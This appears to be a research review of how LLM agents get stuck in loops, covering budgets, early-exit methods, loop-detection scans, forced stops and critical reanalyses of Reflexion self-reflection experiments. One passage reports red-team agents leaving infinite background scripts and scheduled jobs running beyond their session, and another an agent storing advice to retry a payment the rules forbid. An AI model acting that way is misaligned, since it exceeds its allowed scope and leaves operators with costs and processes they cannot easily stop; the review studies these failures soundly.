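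With only ten searches and ten page visits, the informed agent reached 12.8% at 6.8 cents a question. The uninformed agent needed the budget of 100 to reach 12.6%, at 9.9 cents. However, the tracker also contained advice on using tools at different budget levels and an instruction to make the best use of resources. Liu and colleagues didn't include a placebo, so the gain may come from this encouragement instead of the budget figures. Encouragement to use the remaining budget could be the wrong message for a looping agent.

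### Inviting the agent to stop early

A limit would matter less if agents recognised hopeless tasks by themselves. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They recorded runs without a budget, replayed each run up to successive points, and at each point asked the same model how much more it would need to finish. The model could give a range or declare the task impossible.

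All five models were too optimistic. In each of the four test environments, every model underestimated how much more budget it would need more often than it overestimated. In runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after using 60% of the budget. Stopping when a model labeled the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. That could be worthwhile if the saved tokens are used for new attempts.

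Lu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Runaway is Ashamed, But Helpful*, let agents leave a task early in two ways. In one, the instructions invited the agent to choose an "exit" action. In the other, the harness asked the same model after every step whether the run should end. A third version combined the two and ended the run only if both agreed. The results for Llama 3.1 70B on ALFWorld were:

| Method | Tasks solved | Average steps |
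|---|---|---|
| No early exit | 76.1% | 19.0 |
| Invitation to exit | 61.2% | 13.8 |
| Yes-or-no check after each step | 70.2% | 13.4 |
| Both must agree | 80.6% | 17.0 |

Some of the losses in performance were severe, though Lu and colleagues describe them as minor. The invitation cut Mistral 24B's success rate on ALFWorld from 58.2% to 31.3%. On BabyAI, a grid-world navigation task, the yes-or-no check cut Llama 3.1 8B's average run from 27.1 steps to 6.6 and its success rate from 41.1% to 16.1%. All four models in the study are far weaker than current ones, so the exact rates are out of date. An early exit can still be useful if someone else continues the work. When a stronger agent took over after the exit, it achieved better results within the same total number of steps.

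Checking after every step is risky because false stops accumulate. *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which predicts failure from a model's internal activations, gives the example of two checks that each let 98% of successful runs continue. If they wrongly stop different runs, only 96% pass both. With 20 independent checks like these, only 67% would pass them all. Repeated checks on one run usually share some errors, so the real loss would be smaller, but a harness can still reduce it by checking less often.

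*EET* (2026) uses experience from earlier tasks to end coding runs early, which cut the cost of one agent running on GPT-5-mini by 19.4%. The agent solved 56.6% of its tasks with early termination and 55.6% without it.

### Limits that exist but don't bind

A budget works only if it covers the code that repeats. *When Agents Do Not Stop* presents IAL-Scan, a program that looks for missing limits by reading an agent's source code without running it. IAL stands for "infinite agentic loop". The scan has five stages:

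1. It translates the code into a common list of parts, such as loops, retries, model calls, tool calls, additions to the history and limits. This is necessary because many agent frameworks hide repetition. In LangGraph, for example, a developer can create a loop by connecting a tool back to the model, without writing a loop statement.
2. It joins the parts into a graph, with an arrow wherever execution can pass from one part to another.
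3. It searches the graph for cycles, groups of parts in which execution can leave any part and return to it. It keeps a cycle only if the agent can reach it in normal use and the cycle calls a model or tool or makes the history grow.
4. It works out what decides whether the cycle continues and checks whether a firm limit covers the whole cycle. An exit that depends on the model's output doesn't count, because the model may never produce that output.
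5. GPT-5.5 screens the remaining cases for false alarms, and researchers review whatever is left.

The researchers ran the scan on 6,549 agent projects. It found 340 candidates, and the model's screening reduced these to 74. Manual review confirmed 68 failures in 47 projects, a precision of 91.9%. In the other six cases, the scan had missed an existing limit, which in one case was a framework's default of three iterations.

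Less than 1% of the projects searched had confirmed failures, but the true share is probably higher. IAL-Scan covers only Python projects built with eight frameworks, and a review of alerts from two other methods found seven failures it had missed. However, the confirmed failures are faults in the code that allow a cycle to continue without a limit, and many may never have caused a long loop in use.

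A step limit can fail to stop a loop if the step count resets each time the agent restarts. Suppose an agent may take ten steps to write an answer, and an evaluator then rejects the answer and restarts the agent. After 50 rejections, the agent has taken up to 500 steps without ever exceeding its limit of ten. To limit the total, the harness must also cap the number of restarts or count steps across all of them.

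Other projects have no limit. LiteRAG's planner, for example, keeps prompting the model until it gets a plan it can read and accept, so it can loop forever if the model keeps returning malformed plans.

Automatic payments can remove a spending limit in a similar way. *AI makes mistakes, too* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a coding agent that kept reviewing the same data in a loop while its owner, a Semafor journalist, was travelling. The account bought another $5 of credit whenever it ran low, sometimes more than 20 times a day, and the journalist had never set a limit on these purchases. The bill came to almost $500, and there was no refund. Without the automatic purchases, the agent would have stopped when the first $5 ran out.

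### What a forced stop does not undo

In a *hard termination*, the harness ends the run regardless of what the agent proposes next, but it doesn't undo the steps already taken. For example, a coding agent might have renamed a function in one file but not in the files that use it, leaving the program broken.

Harnesses differ in how they handle unfinished edits. In the silent-cap simulation, Gao and Peng assumed that a stopped agent left an empty patch. Nabi and colleagues note that SWE-agent, another coding agent, submits whatever edits exist when it exceeds its cost limit. Submitting the edits can rescue a run in which the agent had already fixed the bug and was repeatedly checking the fix, but it can also deliver an incomplete fix. Running the tests after the stop helps distinguish the two cases, and a saved copy of the original files lets the harness discard bad edits.

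Actions outside the project are harder to reverse. *When Agents Do Not Stop* lists repeated external effects, such as database updates and new support tickets, among the dangers of unbounded loops. An agent limited to 50 steps could still send 50 emails. A harness can therefore set a much lower cap on these actions than on steps, or require a person's approval for them. A forced stop can also leave it unclear whether an action finished. If the time limit expires during a payment, the harness may have no record of whether the payment went through, and a second run could pay again.

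Agents can also start processes that keep running without them. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents their own virtual machines, email accounts and Discord access, and spent two weeks trying to make them fail. A researcher asked an agent called Ash to write the time of its latest check to a file and to monitor whether the file went out of date. Ash started two background scripts, one to update the file and one to watch it, and reported that the setup was complete. Both scripts were infinite loops.

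Ash itself hadn't looped, so it wouldn't have triggered a repetition rule or a step budget. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten of these files, Ash correctly said that they would waste resources and leave processes that would be hard to stop later. But it left the existing scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

In another test, the researchers told Ash and a second agent, Flux, to answer each other's messages with thoughts and a follow-up question. The conversation continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. That is fewer than 7,000 tokens a day, so a daily budget large enough for ordinary work would probably not have stopped it, but a cap on messages between the two agents would have. Flux also set up a scheduled job to check indefinitely for new messages from Ash, and this job would have remained even if someone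 had ended the conversation.

A harness that ends a run therefore also needs to find and stop the scripts and scheduled jobs the agent created. Deleting the whole virtual machine stops them more reliably, but it also destroys any useful work the agent hasn't saved elsewhere.

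## Written self-critique after a failed attempt: Reflexion in ALFWorld

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Labash and Gopinath, 2023) proposed that after a run is stopped, the agent should read the record of what went wrong, write down its mistake and a better plan, and start the task again with those notes in its context. Shinn, Cassano and colleagues (2023) released an expanded version for the NeurIPS conference, along with code and logs. The ALFWorld agent ran on GPT-3, so its scores are out of date, but researchers still use the method and compare new methods with it.

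### From one attempt to the next

Reflexion has four components. The *actor* is the agent. In ALFWorld it followed ReAct, a common pattern in which the model writes a short thought before it acts. The *evaluator* decides whether an attempt succeeded. It can be a model or a set of tests, but in ALFWorld the game reports success. The *self-reflection model* is a language model that reads a failed attempt and writes a *reflection*, an account of what went wrong and what to do next. The *memory* has a short-term part, the trajectory of the current attempt, and a long-term part, the reflections on earlier attempts.

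The algorithm works as follows:

1. The actor attempts the task.
2. The evaluator checks the result. If the attempt succeeded, the run is over.
3. If it failed, the self-reflection model receives the trajectory, the fact that it failed and any earlier reflections, and writes a new reflection.
4. The harness adds the reflection to the long-term memory. It keeps only the latest few, usually one to three, so that the context doesn't grow too long.
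5. The harness resets the environment, and the actor starts again with the task and the stored reflections in its context.
6. The cycle repeats until the actor succeeds or runs out of attempts.

The model's weights never change. Shinn and colleagues call the method "verbal reinforcement learning" because written advice replaces the weight updates that ordinary reinforcement learning uses to make successful behaviour more likely. However, if the agent can keep only three reflections, it no longer has the first one by the fifth attempt.

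The prompt for the self-reflection model contains two examples of failed attempts, each with a suitable reflection, and an instruction to write a new plan that names specific actions. In one example, the agent has to heat a mug but examines the same stove burner four times in a row. The sample reflection identifies the loop and includes a resolution that the agent will try a different action if it gets stuck in a loop again.

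### The trigger and the reset

In ALFWorld, the harness ends an attempt if the agent takes the same action and gets the same response for more than 3 cycles, or if it takes more than 30 actions. The first condition is a loop detector, and the second is a step budget. Shinn and colleagues call the first kind of failure "hallucination" and the second "inefficient planning". The threshold for exact repeats is about the same as in OpenHands. If the agent rewords its action each time, the loop can continue until the 31st action.

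After the reflection, the harness resets the environment, so the objects return to their original places and the agent starts again at step 1. Reflexion therefore ends the attempt and tries to improve the next one, rather than redirecting the agent in the middle of a loop.

The reset undoes any damage and removes the repeated action from the context, where the model might have copied it. But it also undoes useful work, so an agent that had found and cooled a tomato before getting stuck at the microwave would have to do both again. The harness must also be able to restart the task, which is easy in a simulated kitchen but impossible once an agent has sent an email.

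An agent can also reflect during an attempt, without a reset. *ReflAct* (Kim, Rhee and colleagues, 2025) instructs the agent to describe its current state in relation to the goal before each action, whereas ReAct tells it to plan that action. In one ALFWorld task, an agent looking for a bar of soap took a soap bottle out of a cabinet and put it back. With ReAct, it then tried to search the same cabinet again and got stuck in a loop, while with ReflAct it moved on and finished the task.

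With GPT-4o, having the agent reflect at every step raised success on ALFWorld from 85.1% to 93.3% with one attempt per task. Kim and colleagues found that this also beat ReAct with Reflexion added. Because the reflection doesn't wait for a failure, the gain may come mostly from avoiding mistakes early. The success rates don't measure how often reflection frees an agent that is already looping.

Kim and colleagues also measured how strongly a written thought affects a model's next action. They used entropy, which is high when the probability is spread over many actions and low when it is concentrated on a few. When Llama 3.1 8B wrote a thought before acting, the average entropy of its action choices fell from 1.23 to 0.30. In one example, replacing a relevant thought with a wrong one shifted the probabilities towards wrong actions. A stored reflection could have a similar effect for longer,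 since it stays in the context throughout the next attempt.

### The mug and the desk lamp

In one example from Shinn and colleagues, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It planned to find the mug first and then the lamp. After searching some drawers, it went to desk 1, which had both on it. It took the mug but overlooked the lamp, then tried to go to desk 1, where it already was, and nothing happened. It went on to desk 2, which had no lamp, wrote that it had found one, and tried to use it. Nothing happened, so it tried again, and its attempt at the task failed.

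In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug. It also noted that the lamp was on desk 1 and planned to go there first. On the second attempt it went straight to desk 1, took the mug, turned on the lamp and completed the task.

The diagnosis was wrong. The order of the search didn't matter, since the second attempt succeeded with the mug first, the same order the agent had criticised in its reflection. The agent's real mistakes, both missing from the reflection, were overlooking the lamp on desk 1 and then imagining one on desk 2. The only useful part of the reflection was the lamp's location.

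Even the lamp's location may have been partly a lucky guess. The second example in the self-reflection prompt is about looking at a bowl under a desk lamp, in a room with the same list of furniture as the agent's. Its sample reflection recommends looking for the lamp first and places it on desk 1. The agent's reflection matches it almost word for word, with "mug" in place of "bowl". Because the lamp was on desk 1 in both cases, we can't tell from the trace whether the model analysed its failure or copied a template that happened to fit. In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) later found reflections in the project's logs that were about the wrong object.

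### What reflection adds to a restart

Without reflection, the agent solved the mug task on its sixth attempt. Restarting alone can therefore work, so a fair test of reflection has to separate its effect from the effect of restarting.

The baseline in *Reflexion* ends attempts by the same rules as the reflecting agent and also resets the environment, but it skips the reflection. In Shinn and colleagues' code, a single setting turns the stored reflections off. Both versions tried the same 134 tasks repeatedly, and a task counted as solved if any attempt succeeded.

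With reflection, the agent solved 130 of the 134 tasks (97%) over 12 attempts. The baseline, which restarted without reflection, stopped improving between attempts 6 and 7, with 22% of tasks still ending in the repetition that Shinn and colleagues call hallucination. In the first version of the paper, the agent solved 63% of tasks on a single attempt, and the baseline reached 75%. Restarts alone therefore added about 12 percentage points, and reflection another 22.

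If every attempt at every task had an independent 63% chance of success, six attempts would solve 1 − 0.37⁶, or 99.7%, of the tasks. The baseline solved far fewer, so its failures must have been concentrated in tasks that it failed repeatedly. A model that always takes its most probable action would even repeat the whole failed attempt after a reset.

This suggests that a reflection could help by changing the context, even if its advice is useless. The baseline adds no text, so it can't rule this out. A better control would add an irrelevant note, like the placebo in Nabi and colleagues' budget experiment.

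In *VRL-Bench*, Bai, Miao and colleagues (2026) reran the ALFWorld comparison with GPT-4o-mini and up to six attempts. Both conditions used the same first attempt, so luck on that attempt could not favor either one. The table gives the cumulative share of the 134 tasks solved.

| Attempt | Plain restart | Restart with reflection |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| 2 | 64.2% | 68.7% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 76.1% |
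| 4 | 70.9% | 76.1% |
| 5 | 71.6% | 76.1% |
| 6 | 74.6% | 76.1% |

Reflection helped early on, but after the third attempt it solved none of the 32 remaining tasks, while plain restarts solved ten more and nearly caught up. Reflection solved 15 tasks that plain restarts missed, but failed 13 that plain restarts solved.

The gap between the methods shrank from 22 points in 2023 to 1.5 here. The experiments differ in the model, the number of attempts and the control of the first attempt, so it is hard to name one cause. But the strength of the baseline clearly matters. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia, the first version of *Reflexion* reported that restarting solved no additional questions. When Bai and colleagues repeated that test, plain restarts raised the share of correct answers from 36% to 50% over five attempts, and reflection raised it to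 49%.

Bai and colleagues also ran versions in which the harness randomly showed or hid the stored reflections before each new attempt. On ALFWorld, showing the reflections reduced how often the agent exactly repeated an earlier failed sequence of actions, from 37.6% of attempts to 10.9%. Across all versions, none of the 304 exact repeats succeeded, while 137 of the 704 attempts that changed the sequence (19.5%) did.

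These figures can be used to estimate how much reflection helps just by preventing repeats. If every changed attempt had a 19.5% chance of success, an agent without reflections would succeed in about 0.624 × 19.5% = 12% of its later attempts, and an agent with them in about 0.891 × 19.5% = 17%. Preventing repeats would therefore add about five percentage points, even if the advice were no better than a random change. The estimate is rough because exact repeats may be more common on the hardest tasks.

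Hiding the reflections a quarter of the time gave the highest final score, 81.3%. The lead over always showing them and never showing them could be chance, but it is consistent with those two methods solving different tasks. An occasional attempt without the reflections gives the agent a chance to find something they steer it away from.

### WebShop and the need to explore

Shinn and colleagues also tested Reflexion on WebShop, a simulated online store where the agent has to find and buy a product that matches a request. After four attempts at 100 requests, the success rate had risen from 33% to 35% with reflection and from 33% to 34% without it. They stopped the experiment because the agent wasn't improving and its reflections weren't helpful.

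The Reflexion paper concludes that the method struggles with tasks that need very varied behaviour. In ALFWorld, the agent can see from its observations which objects and places it can try next, but in WebShop it has to find search terms that make an imprecise search engine return the right product. A reflection such as "I bought the wrong item" is true but doesn't suggest a better search.

Bai and colleagues repeated this test as well, using three 2026 models and up to six attempts.

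| Model | Plain restart | With reflection | Tokens per request, plain restart and with reflection |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 45% | 51% | 39,000 and 121,000 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 39% | 55% | 22,000 and 79,000 |
| GLM-4.7-FlashX | 50% | 46% | 47,000 and 97,000 |

Only GPT-5.4 nano's gain is clearly larger than chance would explain. Reflexion can therefore help on WebShop, where it failed in 2023, but the gain depends on the model. The method also uses two to four times as many tokens, which could have gone to more plain restarts.

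One of the WebShop runs shows that an agent can loop across attempts as well as within one. GPT-5.4 nano had to buy a foundation in the shade MN4. On the first attempt it chose the right shade but the wrong product. With Reflexion, it looked at another product on the second attempt, without selecting the shade, and then went back to the first product in all four remaining attempts. A rule that checks for repeated actions within an attempt would not detect this loop, because each attempt is short and looks normal by itself.

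Bai and colleagues chose this case to show the advantage of their own method, VEX². After each failure, VEX² prompts the model to list different strategies and divide the remaining attempts among them. For the foundation, the model assigned three attempts to a different product, two to rechecking the first product's options and none to repeating the purchase. The agent succeeded on its second attempt. In six combinations of model and benchmark, VEX² beat plain restarts by 1.6 to 17 percentage points, although both gains with GLM-4.7-FlashX could be due to chance. Reflexion beat plain restarts in four of the six. Telling the agent how many attempts remain and asking it to divide them among different strategies may therefore help more than asking only for a diagnosis.

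### Weaker models

Reflexion also made no difference with starchat-beta, an open model much weaker than GPT-4. The model solved 26% of HumanEval, a set of short Python programming problems, both with and without reflection. Shinn and colleagues took this as a sign that only stronger models can write useful corrections of their own work. This is plausible, because a model has to find a bug before it can explain how to fix it.

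Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found much the same with a small model, Qwen3-4B, in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*. Within three attempts, Reflexion solved 3.5% of WebShop tasks and ReAct without reflection solved 4.5%. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, they solved 12.1% and 12.5%.

Jiang and colleagues then trained the model on sequences of up to three attempts, rewarding it for success in later attempts as well as the current one. This gives the agent a reason to explore early. They also trained the reflection step, using the reward from the following attempt. The agent beat agents trained with standard reinforcement learning by 11 points on Sokoban and 19 on WebShop. Training can therefore teach a small model to use its failures, even if a prompt alone doesn't.

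General ability doesn't fully predict which models benefit from reflection, though. In the WebShop test by Bai and colleagues, GLM-4.7-FlashX did best of the three models with plain restarts but was the only one that did worse with reflection. A model can be good at a task and still write poor advice about it. A higher score doesn't prove that the advice was right, either. In *Illusions of reflection* (2025), reflection raised pass rates on an open-ended task, yet 85% of the attempts after reflection repeated the original type of failure.

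### Reflection without tests

Reflexion did worse than no intervention when the agent had no outside evidence about its mistakes. Shinn and colleagues used GPT-4 to write programs in Rust for 50 hard problems. In the full method, the model wrote its own tests, ran them, reflected on the failures and revised the program. They then removed the tests, the reflections or both.

| Tests | Reflection | Share solved |
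|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.60 |
| no | yes | 0.52 |
| yes | no | 0.60 |
| yes | yes | 0.68 |

Without tests, the agent couldn't tell whether a program was already correct, so it kept revising and broke some programs that had worked. Tests without reflection didn't help either. The agent saw which tests had failed but didn't use that information well when revising. With only 50 problems, a difference of 0.08 is four programs, so the exact sizes of the differences are uncertain.

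The quality of the evidence matters as well. On MBPP, another set of Python problems, Reflexion lowered GPT-4's score from about 80% to 77%, although it raised the score on HumanEval from 80% to 91%. The agent's own tests were worse on MBPP, where about 16% of the programs that passed them were wrong, compared with about 1% on HumanEval. When a wrong program passes, the agent submits it without writing a reflection.

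In ALFWorld, the agent could always tell reliably whether it had succeeded, because the game checked the goal after every action. But the game didn't show why an attempt had failed, so the agent had to work that out from observations such as "Nothing happens". In the mug example, it got the reason wrong.

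## When stored self-critiques repeat the same mistake: the Reflexion logs re-examined

A wrong reflection can do more damage than a wrong action, because the harness puts the reflection back into the context on later attempts. If the agent fails again, it writes its next reflection with the wrong one in its context and may copy it. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) names "self-reinforcing error" as the central risk of storing reflections, and warns that it gets worse the longer an agent runs.

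Dixit and colleagues searched the Reflexion project's ALFWorld logs for this error, which they call *memory confabulation*. The agent stores a false account of the task and keeps acting on it, even though the game shows the correct task at every restart. The logs cover 134 tasks with up to 15 attempts each. The agent solved 84 tasks on the first attempt and wrote at least one reflection on each of the other 50.

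### Measuring how often reflections repeat

The *Reflection Repetition Rate* is the share of reflections after the first that nearly copy an earlier one. If an agent writes five reflections on a task and the last three each nearly copy an earlier one, the rate is 3/4 = 0.75, because four reflections came after the first.

A reflection is a near-copy if its similarity to an earlier one is at least 0.85. Dixit and colleagues calculate similarity with SequenceMatcher, a Python tool that finds matching stretches of text. The formula is 2M/T, where M is the number of matching characters and T is the total number of characters in both texts. Two 200-character reflections reach the threshold if 170 characters match, since 340/400 = 0.85.

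Like the detectors that match text, this measure misses a wrong idea restated in new words. It also counts a long reflection as a near-copy if the only change is from "drawer 1" to "drawer 2", even if the object is in drawer 2. The rate doesn't show whether a reflection is true. An agent that keeps repeating a correct plan but failing to carry it out could have a rate of 1.

Dixit and colleagues call an agent's memory of a task *frozen* if its repetition rate is at least 0.5, as it was for 16 of the 50 tasks. The agent needed an average of 7.6 trials to solve those 16 tasks and 1.5 to solve the others. Across all 50, the rank correlation between the repetition rate and the number of trials was 0.81, where 1 would mean that both put the tasks in the same order.

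Part of this correlation comes from how the rate is calculated. A task with only one reflection can't have a repeat, and each later reflection has more earlier ones to match. If any two reflections had an independent 20% chance of being near-copies, the second reflection would have a 20% chance of matching an earlier one, and the eighth would have a 79% chance. The rate would rise with the number of failures even if repetition didn't cause any of them.

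### The mug and the tomato

The frozen reflections never named the object that the agent had to find or move, which is more worrying than their repetition. Dixit and colleagues checked all 121 reflections across the 16 frozen tasks, and none named it.

In the most extreme case, the agent had to put a cool mug in the coffee machine, but all 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, and it pursued the tomato task for 14 attempts. In two other tasks, the reflections had both the object and the destination wrong. In three more, they had the right destination but the wrong object.

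The count of 121 overstates the number of false beliefs, because Dixit and colleagues treat any reflection that doesn't name the object as confabulated. For example, "I should have searched the drawers first" would count as confabulated, although it might be true and useful.

A result of exactly zero is also surprising for an agent that read the correct task at the start of every attempt. Dixit and colleagues took the object's name from the game's folder name and compared it with the reflection. If folders were matched with the wrong logs, sensible reflections would appear to be about the wrong task. There is no direct evidence that this happened, but the paper doesn't discuss the possibility. Comparing the folder name with the task text in each log would show whether it did.

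### Wiping the memory

Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo to test whether the reflections caused the failures. They wiped the agent's memory before each attempt and allowed up to ten attempts per task. The agent solved two tasks on the first attempt, both of them about examining an object under a lamp. With stored reflections, these had taken seven and eight attempts. It failed all ten attempts at each of the other 14 tasks. Dixit and colleagues conclude that memory was harmful in the two solved tasks, and that the other 14 were too hard for the model with or without memory.

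The evidence that the reflections did harm is weak. A Reflexion agent has no reflections on its first attempt, so if the rerun succeeded on that attempt, wiping the memory can't be the reason. The original agent also had no reflections on its first attempt, and it failed. Dixit and colleagues sometimes number trials from zero, so "one trial" may mean that the agent succeeded on its second attempt. The missing reflection could then have made the difference, but the evidence would be a single rerun of each task. They also selected these two tasks because the original runs went badly, and such tasks tend to go better when rerun, whatever changes. GPT-4o-mini solved both just as quickly with its reflections in place.

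The conclusion about the other 14 tasks conflicts with the paper's table, which gives the trial on which the original agent, with its memory intact, solved each task. The agent solved ten of the 14 within ten attempts, including one listed at trial 2 and another at trial 3, so those ten can't have been too hard for it.

The reflections may have helped even though they didn't name the object, or the original runs and the reruns may have differed in some other way. Shinn and colleagues write that their ALFWorld agent ran on GPT-3, while Dixit and colleagues describe the logs as coming from GPT-3.5 Turbo. One successful rerun took 33 steps, but Shinn and colleagues describe ending attempts after 30, so the step limits may also have differed.

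### Two ways to improve the diagnosis

Dixit and colleagues blame the bad reflections on the game's feedback, which doesn't identify the step that went wrong. They tried two fixes on the 16 frozen tasks.

In *grounded reflection*, the agent must quote the action that failed and the game's response, explain the failure in one sentence, and write a new plan that names exact objects. The agent still decides which step to quote.

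In *programmatic extraction*, ordinary code makes that choice. It searches the trajectory for actions that produced "Nothing happens" and for identical repeated actions, much as a loop detector does. The harness then gives the model the task, these failures and the model's earlier plans, with instructions to explain each failure and write a plan that avoids it, without inventing its own interpretation.

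| Condition | Tasks solved within ten attempts | Reflections naming the object | Average repetition rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original logs | 0 of 16 in the summary row, 12 of 16 by the listed trials | 0% | 0.64 |
| Memory wiped | 2 of 16 | no reflections | no reflections |
| Grounded reflection | 2 of 16 | not reported | not reported |
| Programmatic extraction | 3 of 16 | 86% | 0.10 |
| Ordinary reflection, GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 16 | 100% | 0.53 |

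Programmatic extraction changed the reflections far more than the results. The agent named the right object in 134 of 156 reflections (86%) and seldom repeated itself, but it solved only one more task than it did without memory. Naming the right object is also weak evidence of better diagnosis, because the prompt states the task and the model only has to copy the object's name. The total of 156 reflections is puzzling, because ten attempts at each of the 13 unsolved tasks, plus the few at the solved ones, would give at most 137.

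In the extra task it solved, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It had been following a search plan from a different room layout. The extracted "Nothing happens" response showed that its attempt to use the lamp had failed, so it looked for another lamp and finished the task. Extraction worked well here because the game rejected the crucial action. It would reveal less if an agent put a warm tomato in the microwave without cooling it first, because the game accepts that action.

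GPT-4o-mini is the clearest example of an agent that described its task correctly and still failed. It named the right object in all 142 of its reflections but solved only two tasks. Its reflections were numbered lists, and in one task it began to submit planning text as actions, so every step for nine attempts produced "Nothing happens". When Dixit and colleagues gave it extracted failures, it wrote "check shelf 1 for book" instead of the valid command "go to shelf 1" and looped on invalid commands for 47 steps. The agent may have looped partly because it copied the format of the written advice, which the game didn't accept.

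Because the baseline figures conflict, we can't tell whether either repair helped. If the 0 in the summary row is correct, programmatic extraction solved three tasks that ordinary reflection did not. If the listed trials are correct, ordinary reflection solved 12 of 16 within the same number of attempts, and both repairs did much worse. Even that comparison would be unfair if the model or the step limit had changed. To settle the question, Dixit and colleagues would need to rerun ordinary Reflexion with the same model and settings as the repairs.

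The logs therefore support a narrower claim than the paper makes. They show that an agent can store almost the same reflection many times, and they suggest that some of these reflections were about the wrong task, but they don't establish that the reflections caused the failures. In the randomised test by Bai and colleagues, stored reflections made exact repeats less common on average, though frozen memory may still be a problem in some tasks.

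### Does more specific feedback help?

Dixit and colleagues also compared types of feedback. Memory was frozen in 32% of the ALFWorld tasks that needed a reflection and in 82% of those in WebShop, the simulated store. The WebShop agent learns only whether it succeeded, and 56% of its frozen reflections described the symptom, such as clicking the wrong item, without identifying which requirement the item had failed to meet. On HumanEval, where tests identify the failing check, 17% of the frozen reflections did this. The difference fits their explanation, but shopping and programming differ in many other ways.

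Specific feedback didn't prevent every repeat, either. In one HumanEval problem, the agent had to write a search that narrows down a range. In each of its nine reflections, it concluded that the program didn't update the ends of the range, but it didn't identify which input caused the failure.

Dixit and colleagues then added the failing test and the type of error to the reflection prompt for four frozen HumanEval problems. The agent solved two of the four before the change and two after it, gaining one problem and losing another. It solved the newly gained problem on its first attempt, before it had written any reflections, so the change to the prompt can't explain the gain.

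The average repetition rate on these four problems fell from 0.59 to 0.44 because the agent solved two of them immediately, and those were scored as zero. Dixit and colleagues interpret the drop as a break in the frozen pattern, but on the other two problems, where the agent wrote reflections with the new feedback, the rate rose from 0.50 to 0.75 and from 0.50 to 1.00.

Finding an error and fixing it are also separate abilities in simpler settings. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) tested three older models on their own mistakes in school mathematics. GPT-3.5 recognised 81.5% of its wrong solutions as wrong but corrected only 26.8% of them. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10.1% and corrected 29.1%, which is possible because a model can reach the right answer by solving the problem again without noticing its mistake.

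### Wrong lessons in newer agents

Agents that store lessons for later tasks provide better evidence that bad memories cause harm. *Beyond Self-Reflection* (Zhu, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a customer-service agent that tries to pay for a flight change with a travel certificate, which the rules forbid. When the system rejects the payment, the agent blames the order of its steps and stores advice to reorder them and try the forbidden payment again. Zhu and colleagues call this a *self-confirmation trap*, in which an agent reflecting on a mistake defends it and saves it as advice.

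Zhu and colleagues had people check the lessons from a set of online-shopping tasks that included failed runs. When MiniMax-M2.1 reflected on its own trajectory and stored the result directly, 22% of its lessons were traps. They then selected new tasks in which the harness retrieved one of these traps, and compared runs that kept the lesson with runs in which they removed or corrected it. The error recurred less often without the bad lesson. This is stronger causal evidence than the memory wipe in ALFWorld because the researchers changed the lesson itself, although it covers only selected cases.

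On τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, the agent completed 76.4% of tasks without memory and 77.7% with its own unchecked lessons. The gain is small, but the useful lessons apparently made up for the bad ones.

Zhu and colleagues got better results by having a separate model diagnose the agent's mistakes. Two different models each attempted a task twice. A third model compared the four trajectories and proposed lessons, and the harness stored only the lessons that both original models approved. Just 5% of the stored lessons were traps, and the agent completed 86.6% of the τ²-bench tasks.

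Some of that gain comes from having more attempts to learn from. A method that compared four attempts by the same model, without the outside review, reached 82.3%, and traps made up 11% of its lessons. The main tests also reused the tasks that had produced the lessons, so they partly measure the agent's performance on tasks it has seen before.

The review itself seems to make the kept lessons more accurate. Of the lessons that both reviewers approved, 96.5% were correct, compared with 80% when Zhu and colleagues kept the same number at random. The reviewers rejected 88% of the wrong lessons but also 18% of the correct ones. Losing some correct lessons may be worth it for advice that will stay in memory for a long time.

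### Revising an answer without new evidence

An agent that reflects on a failed run at least has a signal that it failed. In *intrinsic self-correction*, a model reviews its answer without any new information about whether it is right. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that this usually lowered the accuracy of the models of the time. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two.

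Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. When Huang and colleagues did the same, GPT-4's score rose to 97.5%. Their criticism also covers Reflexion's question-answering experiment. Without the correct answers, a model can also change a right answer to a wrong one, as Reflexion did with some Rust programs when it had no tests.

A simple formula from Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, shows how these effects combine. Let a be the share of answers that are right at first, r the share of wrong answers that the revision fixes, and h the share of right answers that it spoils. The change in accuracy is

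(1 − a)r − ah.

Llama 3.1 70B initially answered 89.3% of the yes-or-no questions in the BoolQ test correctly. Revision corrected 35% of its wrong answers and made only 5.4% of its right answers wrong. It still ended with 37 fewer correct answers, because it had started with far more right answers than wrong ones. At the same rates, revision would raise accuracy for any model that started below about 87%.

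The much weaker Llama 3.1 8B scored 17.4% on GSM8K before revision. Revision corrected 381 wrong answers and made 44 correct answers wrong, a gain of 25.5 percentage points. Across 29 models, Zhang found that revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning.

The formula also suggests that it should be safer to ask an agent for a critique after a detector has found a loop than after every action, provided that the detector gives few false alarms. Once an agent is in a loop, its next action is probably wrong, so a revision is unlikely to replace a good action with a bad one. Reviewing every action carries more of that risk because the agent also reviews all the good ones.

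Newer models correct themselves better than those of 2023. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, and found that a second pass improved the combined results on every benchmark. The gains were largest on SAT problems, where the model chooses true or false for each variable so that a list of conditions holds. Answers to these problems are hard to find but easy to check, and revision removed about 66% of the errors on average. It turned correct SAT answers into wrong ones in at most 2.1% of all cases, compared with up to 13.25% on harder reasoning and knowledge tests.

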